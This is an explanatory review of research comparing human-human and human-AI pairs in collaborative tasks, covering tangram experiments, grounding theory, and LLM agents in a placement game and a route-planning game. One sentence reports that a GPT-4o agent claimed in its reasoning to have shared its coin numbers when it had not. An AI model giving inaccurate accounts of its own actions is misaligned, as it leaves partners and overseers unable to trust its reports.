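# LLM Agents as Partners for People in Two-Player Tasks, and Why They Lag Behind Human Pairs

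## What a two-player collaboration test compares

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM agent uses an LLM to choose actions as well as words. It might pick a picture, move an object on a screen or steer a simulated robot. To test how well an agent works as a partner, researchers can give it and a person a task, score them as a pair, and compare the result with what two people achieve on the same task. In most controlled tests of this kind, people do worse with the model than with another person, sometimes even on tasks where two copies of the model do well together.

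In a two-player collaboration test, each player's success depends on what the other does. The two players receive one joint score, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Usually each player also has some private information that the other can learn only through conversation.

### The tangram task

Many of these tests follow a pattern older than language models. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, adapted a task that the psychologists Krauss and Glucksberg had devised in the 1960s. Two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, abstract figures built from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, in two rows of six. The other, the matcher, had them in a random order and had to rearrange them to match. They could talk as much as they liked, but the director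 had to go through the positions in sequence. After each round, the experimenters told the pair which positions were wrong, put both sets of cards in new random orders and started again. Eight pairs each played six rounds, which took about 25 minutes.

Only the director knows the target order, and only the matcher knows the current state of the matcher's cards. Both know that the two sets are identical, and both know what has been said so far. The students drew lots for their roles at the start and kept them throughout. Other tasks leave the roles free. *A Dialogue Game for Eliciting Balanced Collaboration* (Jeknić, Schlangen and Koller, 2024), for example, uses a placement game in which neither player has a target and the two must agree on one. Fixed roles make a failure easier to locate because researchers can test the model in each role, while free roles let them see who takes the lead.

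Tangrams have no ready names, so the pairs had to invent some. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", shortened this to "the person ice skating, with two arms" by the third round, and from the fourth round on called the figure the ice skater. Across all the pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The error rate was only 2%.

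Within a round, later cards need less description because fewer cards remain to confuse them with, and in the first round directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position. The choice narrows at the same rate in every round, so if this fully explained why descriptions got shorter, the saving should have been as large in the sixth round, but it had shrunk to 0.4 words per position. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that by then the pairs were relying on descriptions they had already agreed on, which depended little on the cards still on the table. They also cite an earlier finding by Krauss and Weinheimer that speakers shorten their descriptions with repetition only if the listener can talk back.

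### Common ground and grounding

The pairs were accumulating common ground, which is what both partners know and know that they both know. Private knowledge is not enough. A matcher may think that a figure looks like a skater, but the director cannot safely say "the ice skater" until he has reason to believe that she sees it that way and will expect him to mean it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the process of establishing common ground "grounding". Partners do it through proposals, questions, repairs and acceptances.

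They divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one partner says something. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it, by saying "okay", making a relevant next move, or just continuing to pay attention. The first partner hasn't told the other anything until that evidence is given. If it is missing or wrong, the partners try again. One director in the tangram experiment described a person carrying something, with what looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether it was "the guy that's pointing to the left again?", the director agreed, and in the next round he used her description instead of his own. The matcher asked the director to confirm some addition of hers on 37% of placements in the first round and 2% in the sixth. The simplest exchange, in which the director names a figure and the matcher accepts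 it, rose from 18% of placements to 84%.

How much evidence of understanding two people need depends on their purpose. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for what the two are currently doing. People check little when a friend gossips, but they often repeat a telephone number back digit by digit.

Partners also try to reach that standard with little effort. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, on which partners minimise the work that both of them do, from the first attempt at a reference to its acceptance. It replaced an older view that a speaker looks for the shortest phrase that will do. The principle explains why people so often say something they know to be inadequate. A rough phrase that the listener can correct may take the pair less effort than a perfect one that the speaker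 has to work out alone. A listener who never asks or corrects, even if perfectly obedient, therefore adds to the pair's effort, because the speaker must do all the work in advance.

Typing takes more effort than talking, and it is hard to time a typed "okay" so that it doesn't interrupt. In their review of this research in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) point out that partners who type lose the small spoken signals of attention, but can reread old messages and revise new ones before sending. The 1986 figures came from speech, so they are not a baseline for an experiment in which a person types to a model. That experiment needs its own human pairs, typing in the same interface.

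### The kinds of pairing and the performance gap

Researchers can put a human-human pair, a human-AI pair or an AI-AI pair on the same task, and sometimes one person alone. The quantity of most interest here is the performance gap:

performance gap = mean joint score of human-human pairs − mean joint score of human-AI pairs

A positive gap means people did better with human partners than with LLM agents. For measures where lower is better, such as errors or steps taken, the subtraction is reversed.

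To tell whether the model helped, we also need the score of a person working alone, which the gap does not include. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Invented example | Two people | One person alone | Person with a model | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful but weaker partner | 90 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Partner who gets in the way | 90 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

With the useful partner, the person gains 15 points by working with the model, though a second person would have added 30. Someone with no colleague available would still benefit from the model's help. With the partner that gets in the way, coordinating takes away more than the model contributes, so the person would do better alone.

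In *PARTNR*, Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) had people do household chores in a simulated home, either alone, with another person or with a robot controlled by LLMs from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. People with the robot took 1.5 times as many steps as two people together and 1.1 times as many as one person alone. Other experiments have shown no gap. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals who used AI to develop product ideas performed as well as two-person teams without it.

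In some tasks, the person-alone score means little. In tangram-style experiments, a matcher with no director can only guess, and a random arrangement of 12 cards puts one in the right place on average. These experiments therefore rarely include a person-alone baseline. A mixed pair that scores below a human pair may still be doing far better than either partner could alone.

A much larger body of research compares people who have AI help with people who have none, but this comparison doesn't measure the performance gap. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) reviews such experiments and distinguishes human augmentation, where the combination beats the person alone, from human-AI synergy, where it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, the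 combination beat the person alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The pooled results therefore showed augmentation on average, but not synergy. Neither figure involves a second person, so both are compatible with a large performance gap or with none. Individual results also vary so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

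Testing AI-AI pairs shows whether the model can do the task at all when its partner works the same way. Suppose two models score 95, two people 90 and a mixed pair 75 (invented numbers again). The model can then do the task, so the problem must come from combining it with a person. But a good AI-AI score does not show that the model is a good partner for people. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026), pairs of AI agents produced more creative solutions than pairs of people on all three tasks, which leaves open how a person and an agent would have done together.

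Each of these means must be based on enough pairs. A pair produces one score, so 40 people in human-human pairs yield 20 scores. If there are 20 pairs of each kind and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the gap is √(15²/20 + 15²/20), or about 4.7 points. A measured gap of 15 points is then compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 5 to 25.

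### Measures besides the score

The tangram pairs made so few errors that accuracy alone would have shown almost none of what they learned. They improved by needing less effort, so experimenters also count words, turns and time. When a task has many parts, experimenters record how much of it the pair completed. Chang and colleagues, for instance, report both the share of a chore's requirements that the players met and whether they finished the whole chore.

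Word counts are harder to interpret when one partner is a model. People put effort into every word, so a falling count is a sign of growing common ground. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that a model has no such incentive to be brief. It can keep sending long messages, which the person has to read, after the pair has agreed on everything.

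A test can also compare how people rate their partners. Jones and colleagues asked players to rate on a seven-point scale how helpful their partner had been, and how far it had taken their perspective, used their shared history and adapted to them. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) contains two questionnaires for such ratings, the Perceived Cooperativity and Teaming Perception Scales. In one of the studies behind them, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a GPT-4o mini chatbot that the researchers had designed to be more or less cooperative. Ratings do not simply follow the score. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) cites experiments with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. People preferred agents with hand-written rules to agents that had learned by trial and error,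 although the scores were similar.

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose also measuring what the person learns, how much mental effort the work takes, and how well the pair recovers from misunderstandings. They concede that tests with real participants are slow and expensive, and would use them mainly for systems close to release.

### What a fair comparison needs

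A performance gap is evidence about the partner only if only the partner differs between the two kinds of pair. Both should use the same interface, even in small details. Jones and colleagues sent everyone to an online waiting room, where those assigned to GPT-5 waited for a random time, as if the program were looking for another person. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran every combination of person and GPT-5.2 as director and matcher on one platform, with the dots that show a partner is typing.

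Instructions should match too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that for human baselines in general, people and AI systems should work with the same instructions, response format and tools. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5 the text that people saw, plus directions for formatting its answers. Zeng and colleagues also spelled out norms that people follow without being told, such as keeping messages short. This makes the instructions unequal, but the difference favours the model, so it cannot by itself explain why a model does badly.

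Without random assignment, a gap between human-human and human-AI pairs may reflect differences between the people in them. Fukushima and colleagues, whose AI players follow rules and are not LLMs, took their human-human Hanabi games from a public website whose community publishes its own system of signals. Their human-AI games came from a 2017 experiment with a different interface, so a difference between the two sets could come from the partner, the players' experience or the rules of the interface. Their comparison among three AI partners is more reliable, because the 2017 experiment assigned the partner at random for every game. Even with random assignment, the groups can become less comparable as people drop out. Of the 168 people whom Jones and colleagues recruited for their first experiment, 59 did not finish, some because they or their partner had disconnected. An AI partner seldom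 leaves early, so human-human pairs have twice the chance of losing a member, and those that last may be unusually patient.

Finally, experimenters need a stated rule on whether to tell people that their partner is a model. Jones and colleagues didn't tell them and used only the neutral word "partner". Zeng and colleagues told people that the partner would be either a human or an AI, without saying which. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a study of three-member groups, students believed that both of their teammates were other students and learned the truth afterwards. If people know, their expectations of AI affect the result. Saying nothing reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because people form their own view. In the first experiment of Jones and colleagues, 83% of those who played with GPT-5 concluded that their partner was an AI.

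## A placement game and its instruction-following baseline agent

Jeknić and colleagues designed their placement game so that neither player starts in charge. Neither has a target layout to guide the other towards, so the two have to work out who proposes and who agrees. The research began as Jeknić's master's thesis, according to Saarland University's *Paper accepted at SIGDIAL 2024* (2024). The researchers first recorded how pairs of people played, then replaced one player with a simple LLM agent that only follows instructions. People playing with the agent scored lower than human pairs, even those in which one person led and the other followed.

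### The game and its score

Both players see the same cartoon room, a kitchen in the first round and a living room in the second. It contains five movable objects: a pillow, a pair of trousers, a rubbish bag, a flat cap and a cowboy hat. These start in random positions that differ between the two players. Each player drags the objects around their own board with a mouse, and the pair tries to finish with every object in the same place on both boards. The players can't see each other's boards and can communicate only by typed chat. The software prevents them from stacking objects, so they can't agree on one spot and pile everything there. They have to describe five different places, usually by naming the furniture.

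The joint score depends on Manhattan distance, which is the horizontal distance between two points plus the vertical distance. If one player's pillow is at (120, 80) and the other's is at (130, 85), the distance is 10 + 5 = 15. The game averages this over the five objects:

mean distance = (1/5) × Σ (|x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|)

It then converts the mean into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for smaller distances. Players who scored above 99 received a bonus. Neither the time taken nor the number of messages affects the score.

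Jeknić and colleagues don't give the conversion formula, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A natural choice would be a linear scale, with 100 for a perfect match and 0 for objects in opposite corners of the board. Two random points on a line are on average a third of its length apart, so two randomly arranged boards would score about 67 on this scale. A score of 84 would then be only about halfway between a random arrangement and a perfect match.

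### How human pairs divided the work

The human players came from Prolific, which recruits people for paid studies. In an early version of the paper, Jeknić and colleagues sorted 73 games by hand into four strategies: Leader (32.9%), back and forth (37.0%), grip tightening (11.0%) and grip loosening (19.2%). The published version has 71 games, and its percentages correspond to two fewer back-and-forth games and no change in the other strategies.

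In a Leader pair, one player makes most of the decisions in each round. The leader's messages tend to be short commands, and the follower mostly accepts them or asks for clarification. One leader suggested using the corners of the picture, then listed positions for all five objects in a single message and told the partner to push them to the edge, even if that left them half hidden. The conversation took about two minutes. In 16 of the 24 Leader pairs the same person led throughout, and in six the players swapped roles. In the other two, both tried to lead.

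Back-and-forth pairs collaborated in a balanced way, sharing the decisions. Some explicitly took turns choosing. More often, one player proposed a place for one object, and the other accepted and proposed a place for the next. These players hedged more, with question marks and words like "maybe". They also joked about the furniture, for instance by putting a hat on the fridge as if the fridge were wearing it.

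The remaining pairs changed between rounds. Grip-tightening pairs began with a back-and-forth exchange and ended with one player leading, sometimes because the first round had gone badly and sometimes because it had gone so well that one person could direct the second alone. Grip-loosening pairs began with a leader and became more balanced. Typically, one player had not understood the task at first or was reluctant to talk, and became more active after the other had led them through a round.

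The published chart gives the mean scores and the percentage of bonuses, which convert into whole numbers of pairs:

| Strategy | Pairs | Mean score, kitchen | Mean score, living room | Pairs above 99, kitchen | Pairs above 99, living room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 24 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 3 | 5 |
| Back and forth | 25 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 6 | 14 |
| Grip tightening | 8 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Grip loosening | 14 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 3 | 5 |

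Leader pairs had the lowest mean score in both rounds. They also improved least, by 0.8 points, while back-and-forth pairs gained 2.0 and more than doubled their number of near-perfect scores.

### The dominance score

To check their sorting by hand, Jeknić and colleagues also calculated how far one player dominated the chat. They define a player's verbosity as the mean length of that player's messages and volume as the percentage of the pair's messages that the player sent. With A as the player who sent more messages and B as the other, the relative difference in volume is

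RD = (volume_A − volume_B) / (volume_A + volume_B)

The logistic function L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns this difference into a weight, and each player's dominance score is verbosity times weight:

D_A = verbosity_A × L(RD)

D_B = verbosity_B × (1 − L(RD))

If A sends 60% of a pair's messages, averaging 10 words each, and B sends 40%, averaging 8 words each, then RD is 0.2 and L(0.2) is about 0.55. A's dominance score is therefore 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 and B's is 8 × 0.45 = 3.6, a difference of 1.9.

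The average differences broadly match the strategies. In Leader pairs, the difference rose from 1.47 in the first round to 2.37 in the second, while in back-and-forth pairs it fell from 1.17 to 0.98. It rose from 0.88 to 1.70 in pairs that tightened control and fell from 1.42 to 0.99 in pairs that loosened it. But the first-round values for Leader and back-and-forth pairs are close, so the difference would be a poor way to classify a single game.

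Its formula also often lets message length decide the result, because RD can never exceed 1 and the weight for the more talkative player therefore always lies between 0.5 and 0.73. If A sends 60% of the messages as five-word commands and B sends 40% as ten-word replies, A scores 2.7 and B scores 4.5. A then appears less dominant despite giving the orders, which is a real risk in a game whose leaders favour short commands. Jeknić and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores message content, and suggest that an LLM could assess it in future.

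### Whether having a leader lowers the score

Jeknić and colleagues conclude that balanced pairs play the game most effectively. They point out that leaders can't see the follower's board, so they can't tell whether the follower carried out an instruction correctly. Their example of a back-and-forth game shows how talk can make up for this. One player put the blue hat on the toaster, "covering the toaster itself". The partner checked that this meant covering it and not sitting on top of it, and the first player added which part of the toaster should still be visible. This exchange is grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense, and it fixes the position much more precisely than "on the toaster" does.

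The scores support this conclusion less strongly than the averages suggest. The researchers report no standard deviations or significance tests, but the bonus counts allow a rough test. In the living room, 14 of 25 back-and-forth pairs scored above 99, compared with 5 of 24 Leader pairs. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the two strategies were equally good. But this is the most striking of several possible comparisons. The same test on the kitchen round, where the counts were 6 and 3, gives 46%.

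More importantly, the pairs chose their own strategies, so whatever led them to choose one may also have affected their scores. A player who barely understands the task will probably leave the decisions to the partner and also misplace objects. If that player catches on after one round, the pair may start to share the decisions. Otherwise it stays a Leader pair. The Leader group would then contain the pairs with the most confused players, and its average would be low even if having a leader did no harm.

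The pairs that changed strategy fit this explanation. Grip-loosening pairs had a leader in the kitchen, yet they scored 96.1 there, almost the same as the 96.3 of back-and-forth pairs. Grip-tightening pairs had a leader in the living room and scored 97.5 there, 0.8 points below the back-and-forth pairs and 3.8 above the Leader pairs. These groups had only 14 and 8 pairs, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it is evidence against a large effect of leadership itself.

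A few bad games could also account for much of the deficit. The Leader group includes the two pairs in which both players tried to lead, so those pairs don't really show one person following another. If they had averaged about 57 in the kitchen and the other 22 had matched the rest of the sample, the Leader mean would still have been 92.9. Some Leader pairs may also have put in less effort and settled for a quick result, since the score doesn't depend on time. The pair that used the corners finished in two minutes, while one grip-tightening pair spent almost seven on its kitchen, discussing whether the pillow should touch the light bulb.

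### How the agent follows an instruction

The agent always plays a Leader game with the person as leader. It opens the chat by asking for instructions, then only reacts to the person's messages and makes no proposals of its own. The agent processes each message in up to three steps.

In the first step, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, checks whether the message contains an instruction. The prompt includes seven sample messages with the correct answers. "Put hat on sink" counts as an instruction, and "do you have a toaster?" does not. If the model's output is no, nothing on the agent's board moves.

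If the model answers yes, it then extracts the object to move, a landmark and a direction, and must match each to the closest term on a fixed list. The list has five objects, seven landmarks (fridge, toaster, lamp, stove, oven, counter and sink) and four directions (on, next to, above and below). The matching lets a person write "jeans" for the trousers, "cushion" for the pillow or "ceiling light" for the lamp. Examples in the prompt show the model how to convert such terms.

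The last step involves no language model. Handwritten rules turn the three terms into coordinates, using a stored position for each landmark:

| Direction | New horizontal position | New vertical position |
|---|---|---|
| On | same as landmark | same as landmark |
| Next to | landmark + 10 | same as landmark |
| Above | same as landmark | landmark − 10 |
| Below | same as landmark | landmark + 10 |

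Vertical coordinates increase down the screen, so subtracting 10 moves an object up. The new coordinates go into the agent's world state, its record of where its own five objects are.

The agent can place an object in at most 28 positions, one for each combination of seven landmarks and four directions. The person can drag an object to any free point on the board, but does not know which positions the agent can use.

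### Left of the sink

Suppose the sink's stored position is (200, 150). The person drags the cowboy hat to a point 10 units to the left, at (190, 150), and tells the agent to put the hat to the left of the sink. The model recognises an instruction and correctly extracts the hat and the sink. The list of directions doesn't include "left", so the model returns "next to". The rule adds 10 to the sink's horizontal position and puts the agent's hat at (210, 150). The two hats are now 20 units apart, on opposite sides of the sink. If the other four objects match, the mean distance is 20/5 = 4.

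If the person had chosen a point 10 units to the right of the landmark, the hats would have matched exactly. In general, an object that the person puts d units to the left of a landmark ends up d + 10 units from its counterpart, and an object d units to the right ends up |d − 10| units away.

The language model follows its prompt correctly in this example, because one of the sample answers in the prompt converts "to the left of the water faucet" into "next to". A much stronger model with the same prompt and rules would put the hat in the same wrong place.

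People solved this problem in the human games. When a player in the example above suggested putting the cowboy hat on the counter next to the tap, the partner asked which side, and the player said the left. The agent never asks such questions, and it couldn't use the answers because its rules have only one position for "next to".

The human chats contain other instructions that the agent couldn't handle. One leader wrote "put it on the stove" after the partner had mentioned a leftover hat. The agent's prompts contain only the current message, so they would not have shown what "it" referred to. The leader who used the corners of the picture named no landmark and put five objects into one message, while the prompts are written for a single object and place. Some players lined up trouser legs with cupboard doors, which no combination of the allowed terms can express. People who played with the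 agent may have adapted by writing simpler messages, but they couldn't see its board, so they couldn't tell which messages had worked.

It is unclear how much of the agent's lost score comes from coarse positions. If, as before, the scale is linear from opposite corners to a perfect match and the board measures 100 by 100 units, the pair loses 2 points for putting the hat on the wrong side of the sink. They would lose 10 if all five objects were misplaced in this way. They lose more for leaving an object in its random starting position, about 6.7 points on average, whatever the size of the board. The agent's mean score was almost 16 points short of perfect, which is what a pair would lose if two or three of the five objects never moved. On these assumptions, ignored or badly misread messages may have mattered more than small errors of position. Jeknić and colleagues have made their code and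 data public, so other researchers could check this by comparing the distances object by object.

### The result with ten participants

Ten people played online with the agent and scored a mean of 84.2 (84.17 in the preprint by Jeknić and colleagues). All the agent's landmarks are in the kitchen, so the human kitchen round is the right comparison. The mean for that round works out at 95.1 across all 71 human pairs, a gap of 10.9 points. For Leader pairs alone, the mean is 92.9, a gap of 8.7 points.

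The mean score was 15.8 points below perfect in games with the agent and 7.1 points below in Leader games. If the scale is linear, objects in games with the agent ended up more than twice as far apart as in Leader games, and more than four times as far apart as in back-and-forth games.

The agent's mean comes from only ten scores, and the paper doesn't report how much they varied. If their standard deviation was 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 77 to 91, just short of the Leader mean. With a standard deviation above about 12, the interval would include the Leader mean. One very bad game can also change the average of so few scores considerably. For example, nine scores of 89 and one of 40 would produce a mean of 84. Jeknić and colleagues call the agent's score "significantly lower" than that of human Leader pairs, but they present no statistical test. An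 agent this limited probably does do worse than a human follower, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

The ten participants were also a separate batch. The paper doesn't mention random assignment to human and AI partners or say whether the participants knew that their partner was a program.

The comparison with Leader pairs is meant to hold the strategy constant, so that only the partner differs. To support it, Jeknić and colleagues report that the dominance scores of the person and the agent differed by 2.02 on average, which is between the first-round and second-round values for human Leader pairs. But an agent that says very little will produce a large difference however well it plays. The similar values therefore show that the conversations were similarly lopsided, but not that the agent followed the way a person does.

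Human followers were often quite active. In one Leader game, the follower asked where her partner's rubbish bag was, moved her own bag there and asked about the cushion next. She asked about the trousers, mentioned that she had one hat left, and said at the end that the boards should match. Her partner chose most of the positions, but she made sure that the pair dealt with every object. The agent was not designed to remind a human partner about a forgotten object, such as the trousers.

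People who played with the agent also had to lead, even those who would have preferred to share the decisions or follow. In human Leader pairs, one person led because they took charge or because their partner asked them to.

So the agent differs from a human follower in its language model, its coarse positions, its lack of memory for earlier messages and its failure to ask or check. The score of 84.2 reflects all of these together. It is a result for one simple program built around a 2023 model, and most of that program's obvious limits come from its prompts and rules. Jeknić and colleagues accept much of this, calling the agent "a relatively simple baseline" and saying that a more elaborate one might close the gap to human performance, at least to that of Leader pairs. The group's next agent, described in *Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game* (Jeknić, Duchnowski and Koller,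 2025), has explicit state tracking but plays a route-planning game, so its results can't show how well a better agent would do in the placement game.

### Versions of the agent that would separate the causes

The easiest experiment would keep the prompts and rules and change only the language model. Researchers would have to change it anyway, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* page says GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct will shut down on September 28, 2026. The page recommends GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini as replacements. If the score rose sharply with a newer model, misread messages were a large part of the problem. If it stayed near 84, that would suggest the problem lies in the design around the model.

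A person could also replace the language model, reading each message and choosing terms from the same lists while the rules moved the objects. This would show roughly how well the agent could do if it understood every message perfectly but could still use only 28 positions. If the result were 86, for example, no improvement in the language model could raise the agent's score much.

Researchers could test the effect of coarse positions by letting the model choose any coordinates on the board while keeping the agent as passive as before. Adding the earlier messages to the prompt should be tested separately, since memory and precision are different abilities. If a silent agent with free coordinates reached about 93, passivity would not be needed to explain the gap between the agent and Leader pairs. Any remaining gap between the agent and back-and-forth pairs would need an explanation.

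Initiative is harder to isolate because it can compensate for coarse positions. A proactive agent could propose places that its rules can represent exactly, such as the cap centred on the toaster. It might then score well with its original 28 positions, simply because it had chosen targets that it could hit. Testing each improvement separately would miss this, so the experiment needs all four combinations:

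| | Only follows instructions | Also proposes and asks questions |
|---|---|---|
| 28 fixed positions | The original design | Can choose targets that it is able to hit |
| Any position on the board | Shows the effect of precision alone | Shows the two improvements together |

All four versions should use the same language model. Proposing and asking in the right-hand column could also be tested separately. Testing an agent that asks "left or right?" but never suggests a place would show how much of the benefit comes from repairing misunderstandings.

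In *When Should I Lead or Follow* (Lobo, Koch and colleagues, 2024), 60 people each played a cooperative video game called Geometry Friends with an AI partner that led, one that followed and one that shifted between the two. This design would suit this experiment because everyone plays with all three partners, so differences in skill between people cannot favour one of them. In the placement game, the order of the partners would also need to vary, since human pairs generally did better in their second round.

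If each person played with only one version and scores had a standard deviation of 10, each version would need a little over 20 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.7 points. The four versions would need about 85 people in total, fewer than the 142 who played in the published human games.

Human pairs should play during the same period, and participants should be randomly assigned a human or agent partner. Researchers could tell some of the human pairs to appoint a leader and others to take turns. If the pairs with an appointed leader scored as well as the other pairs, the low scores of the original Leader pairs would probably have come from the people in them. The passive agent's score of 84 would then need another explanation.

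## Keeping track of the task and of what the partner knows

The placement agent's world state held the positions of its own five objects and nothing about its partner. In a longer task, such as planning a route with someone, an agent also has to track which steps the pair has agreed on and what each has revealed to the other.

A language model that can reread the chat still has to work out the current plan at every turn, because the chat lists messages in the order the players sent them, and accepted proposals sit next to ones the partner turned down or ignored. Suppose two players are planning a walk through a house. One suggests the kitchen as the next room, the other would prefer the bathroom, and the first replies, "Fine, and from there I get 4 coins to the study." Neither player has written that the bathroom is now the next room, so the partner has to infer that "there" means the bathroom.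 If the partner takes it to mean the kitchen, it records 4 coins for the hallway from the kitchen to the study, and any later plan that uses that hallway may be wrong too.

### A house with two sets of coins

Jeknić and colleagues built a house like this for the route-planning game that followed their placement game. It is a two-player version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Nobody knows a method that finds the best trip quickly in every large case. In the game, the cities are rooms, and a hallway connects every pair of rooms. An evil wizard has imprisoned the players in two parallel dimensions of the house, so they see the same rooms but different coins in the hallways. To break the curse, they must agree on one route that visits every room once and returns to the start. They pool the coins they collect:

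value of a route = Σ (coins of player A + coins of player B), over the hallways used

Each player sees only their own coins, and they can communicate only by typed chat. Neither has a fixed role.

Suppose the pair is choosing the first of three possible rooms:

| Next room | Player A's coins | Player B's coins | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Third | 6 | 6 | 12 |

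Player A prefers the first room and player B the second, but the third is best for the pair. If each player only names a favourite, the third room may never come up. They can find it only by exchanging numbers.

The best next step may still not be part of the best route, because a high-value hallway can lead to a room whose other hallways have low values. The houses used to test the agents have six rooms, which gives 15 hallways and 5!/2 = 60 different round trips. A pair that chose a route at random would find the best one about 2% of the time, assuming only one is best. If one player typed out all 15 of their hallway values, the other would have all the information needed to solve the puzzle, although a person would still have to compare many routes.

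### Four agents with different records

All four agents use OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each time a message arrives, the model writes out its reasoning, a list of actions and a reply. The actions include suggesting a path, agreeing, rejecting, asking, informing, marking a room as agreed and submitting the route. All the agents receive their own coin numbers as input, but they differ in what other records the software keeps for them.

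The baseline agent gets a running list of its actions. The partner-graph agent also gets a map of the partner's coins, which a separate language-model module fills in by extracting new numbers from each message. The state-tracking agent keeps that map but replaces the action list with two lists, one of rooms the pair has agreed to visit and one of the rooms that remain. The solver agent has the same records plus the best route that an ordinary optimisation program can calculate from them.

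Each agent played 100 games against a copy of itself, on six pairs of coin maps that the researchers had made by hand. The players had up to 15 turns each. The table gives the percentage of games in which both submitted the same route, in which that route was valid (every room once, then back to the start), and in which it was also the best possible:

| Agent | Same route | Valid route | Best route | Best as a share of valid |
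|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99 | 71 | 28 | 39 |
| Partner graph | 100 | 65 | 25 | 38 |
| State tracking | 99 | 86 | 17 | 20 |
| Solver | 98 | 98 | 45 | 46 |

The copies almost always agreed on a route, but for three of the four agents that route often broke the rules. The baseline agent frequently lost track of which rooms it still had to visit. It also forgot things that one of the players had already said, and in one case it wrote in its reasoning that it had shared its coin numbers when it had not.

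The agent also made mistakes that better records would not have prevented. In one example, the partner's proposal was worth 9 coins to the pair and the agent's own best option was worth 11. The agent's reasoning included both totals, but it misapplied the goal and accepted the proposal worth 9 because that suited the partner's coins better.

The partner graph produced no measurable improvement. Jeknić and colleagues suggest that neither the valid-route nor the best-route figure measures how well an agent tracks its partner's knowledge. That explanation is hard to accept for the best-route figure, because reliably finding the best joint route requires knowing the partner's coins. Errors in the graph may also explain the result. The module had trouble with messages that accepted a suggestion and then mentioned the coins available "from there", because it received no record of where the pair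 was.

The lists of visited and remaining rooms addressed this directly. The module now also received the last agreed room, and valid routes rose to 86%, but best routes fell from 28% to 17%. That drop could be chance, since a difference that large would arise roughly 9% of the time between equally good agents. If it is real, its cause is unclear, because the researchers changed several things together. They removed the action list, which had been the agent's only separate record of what it had told its partner. They also merged two reasoning steps, the second of which had been for listing missing information. Either change could have led the agent to settle on a route after collecting fewer numbers. Jeknić and colleagues instead suspect that the partner-graph module becomes unreliable when it is used alongside other modules.

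The solver agent did best, and the last column of the table helps to explain why. Of the baseline's valid routes, 39% were the best possible. If the baseline had produced valid routes in 98% of its games, and the same share of those routes had been the best possible, about 39% of all its games would have ended with the best route. So roughly 11 of the 17 percentage points between the baseline and the solver agent come from finishing with a valid route more often, and 6 from choosing better among valid routes. If the 100 games were independent, the overall difference would arise by chance about 2% of the time. They were not fully independent, because the same six pairs of maps were used repeatedly.

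### Coins that the partner has not mentioned

An exact solver always finds the best route if it has all the numbers and is free to choose any route. The solver agent missed the best route in more than half of its games, so either its solver must have lacked information, used false entries or started too late, or the language model did not follow the solver's advice.

Missing information has a predictable effect, because the solver counts every coin number that the partner has not yet reported as zero. Take the three rooms again, with player A as the agent, and suppose player B has mentioned only the 9 coins on the way to the second room. The table shows the totals that the agent would calculate with three different ways of filling the gaps:

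| Next room | Gaps count as 0 | Gaps count as 5 | Gaps count as 9 | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 14 | 18 | 10 |
| Second | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Third | 6 | 11 | 15 | 12 |

With zeros, the solver recommends the second room and ranks the third, which is actually the best, last. In general, zeros make the solver favour hallways that the players have already discussed. Among the others, it favours those where the agent itself has many coins, as if the partner's coins didn't matter. A pair can therefore keep improving a plan around the first few rooms that came up and never ask about the rest.

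Filling the gaps with a middling number such as 5 removes the general preference for hallways, but the agent would still pick the wrong room here. Filling them with the highest possible number works better if the agent asks questions before choosing. It would first ask about the first room and learn that the partner gets 1 coin there, which lowers that room's total from 18 to 10. The third room would then lead with 15. After another question, its total would fall to 12, still ahead of the other two, and the agent could stop. Similarly, a complete route with no gaps must be the best if its total beats the highest possible total of every other route. This method takes more questions, and in self-play each player had only 15 turns.

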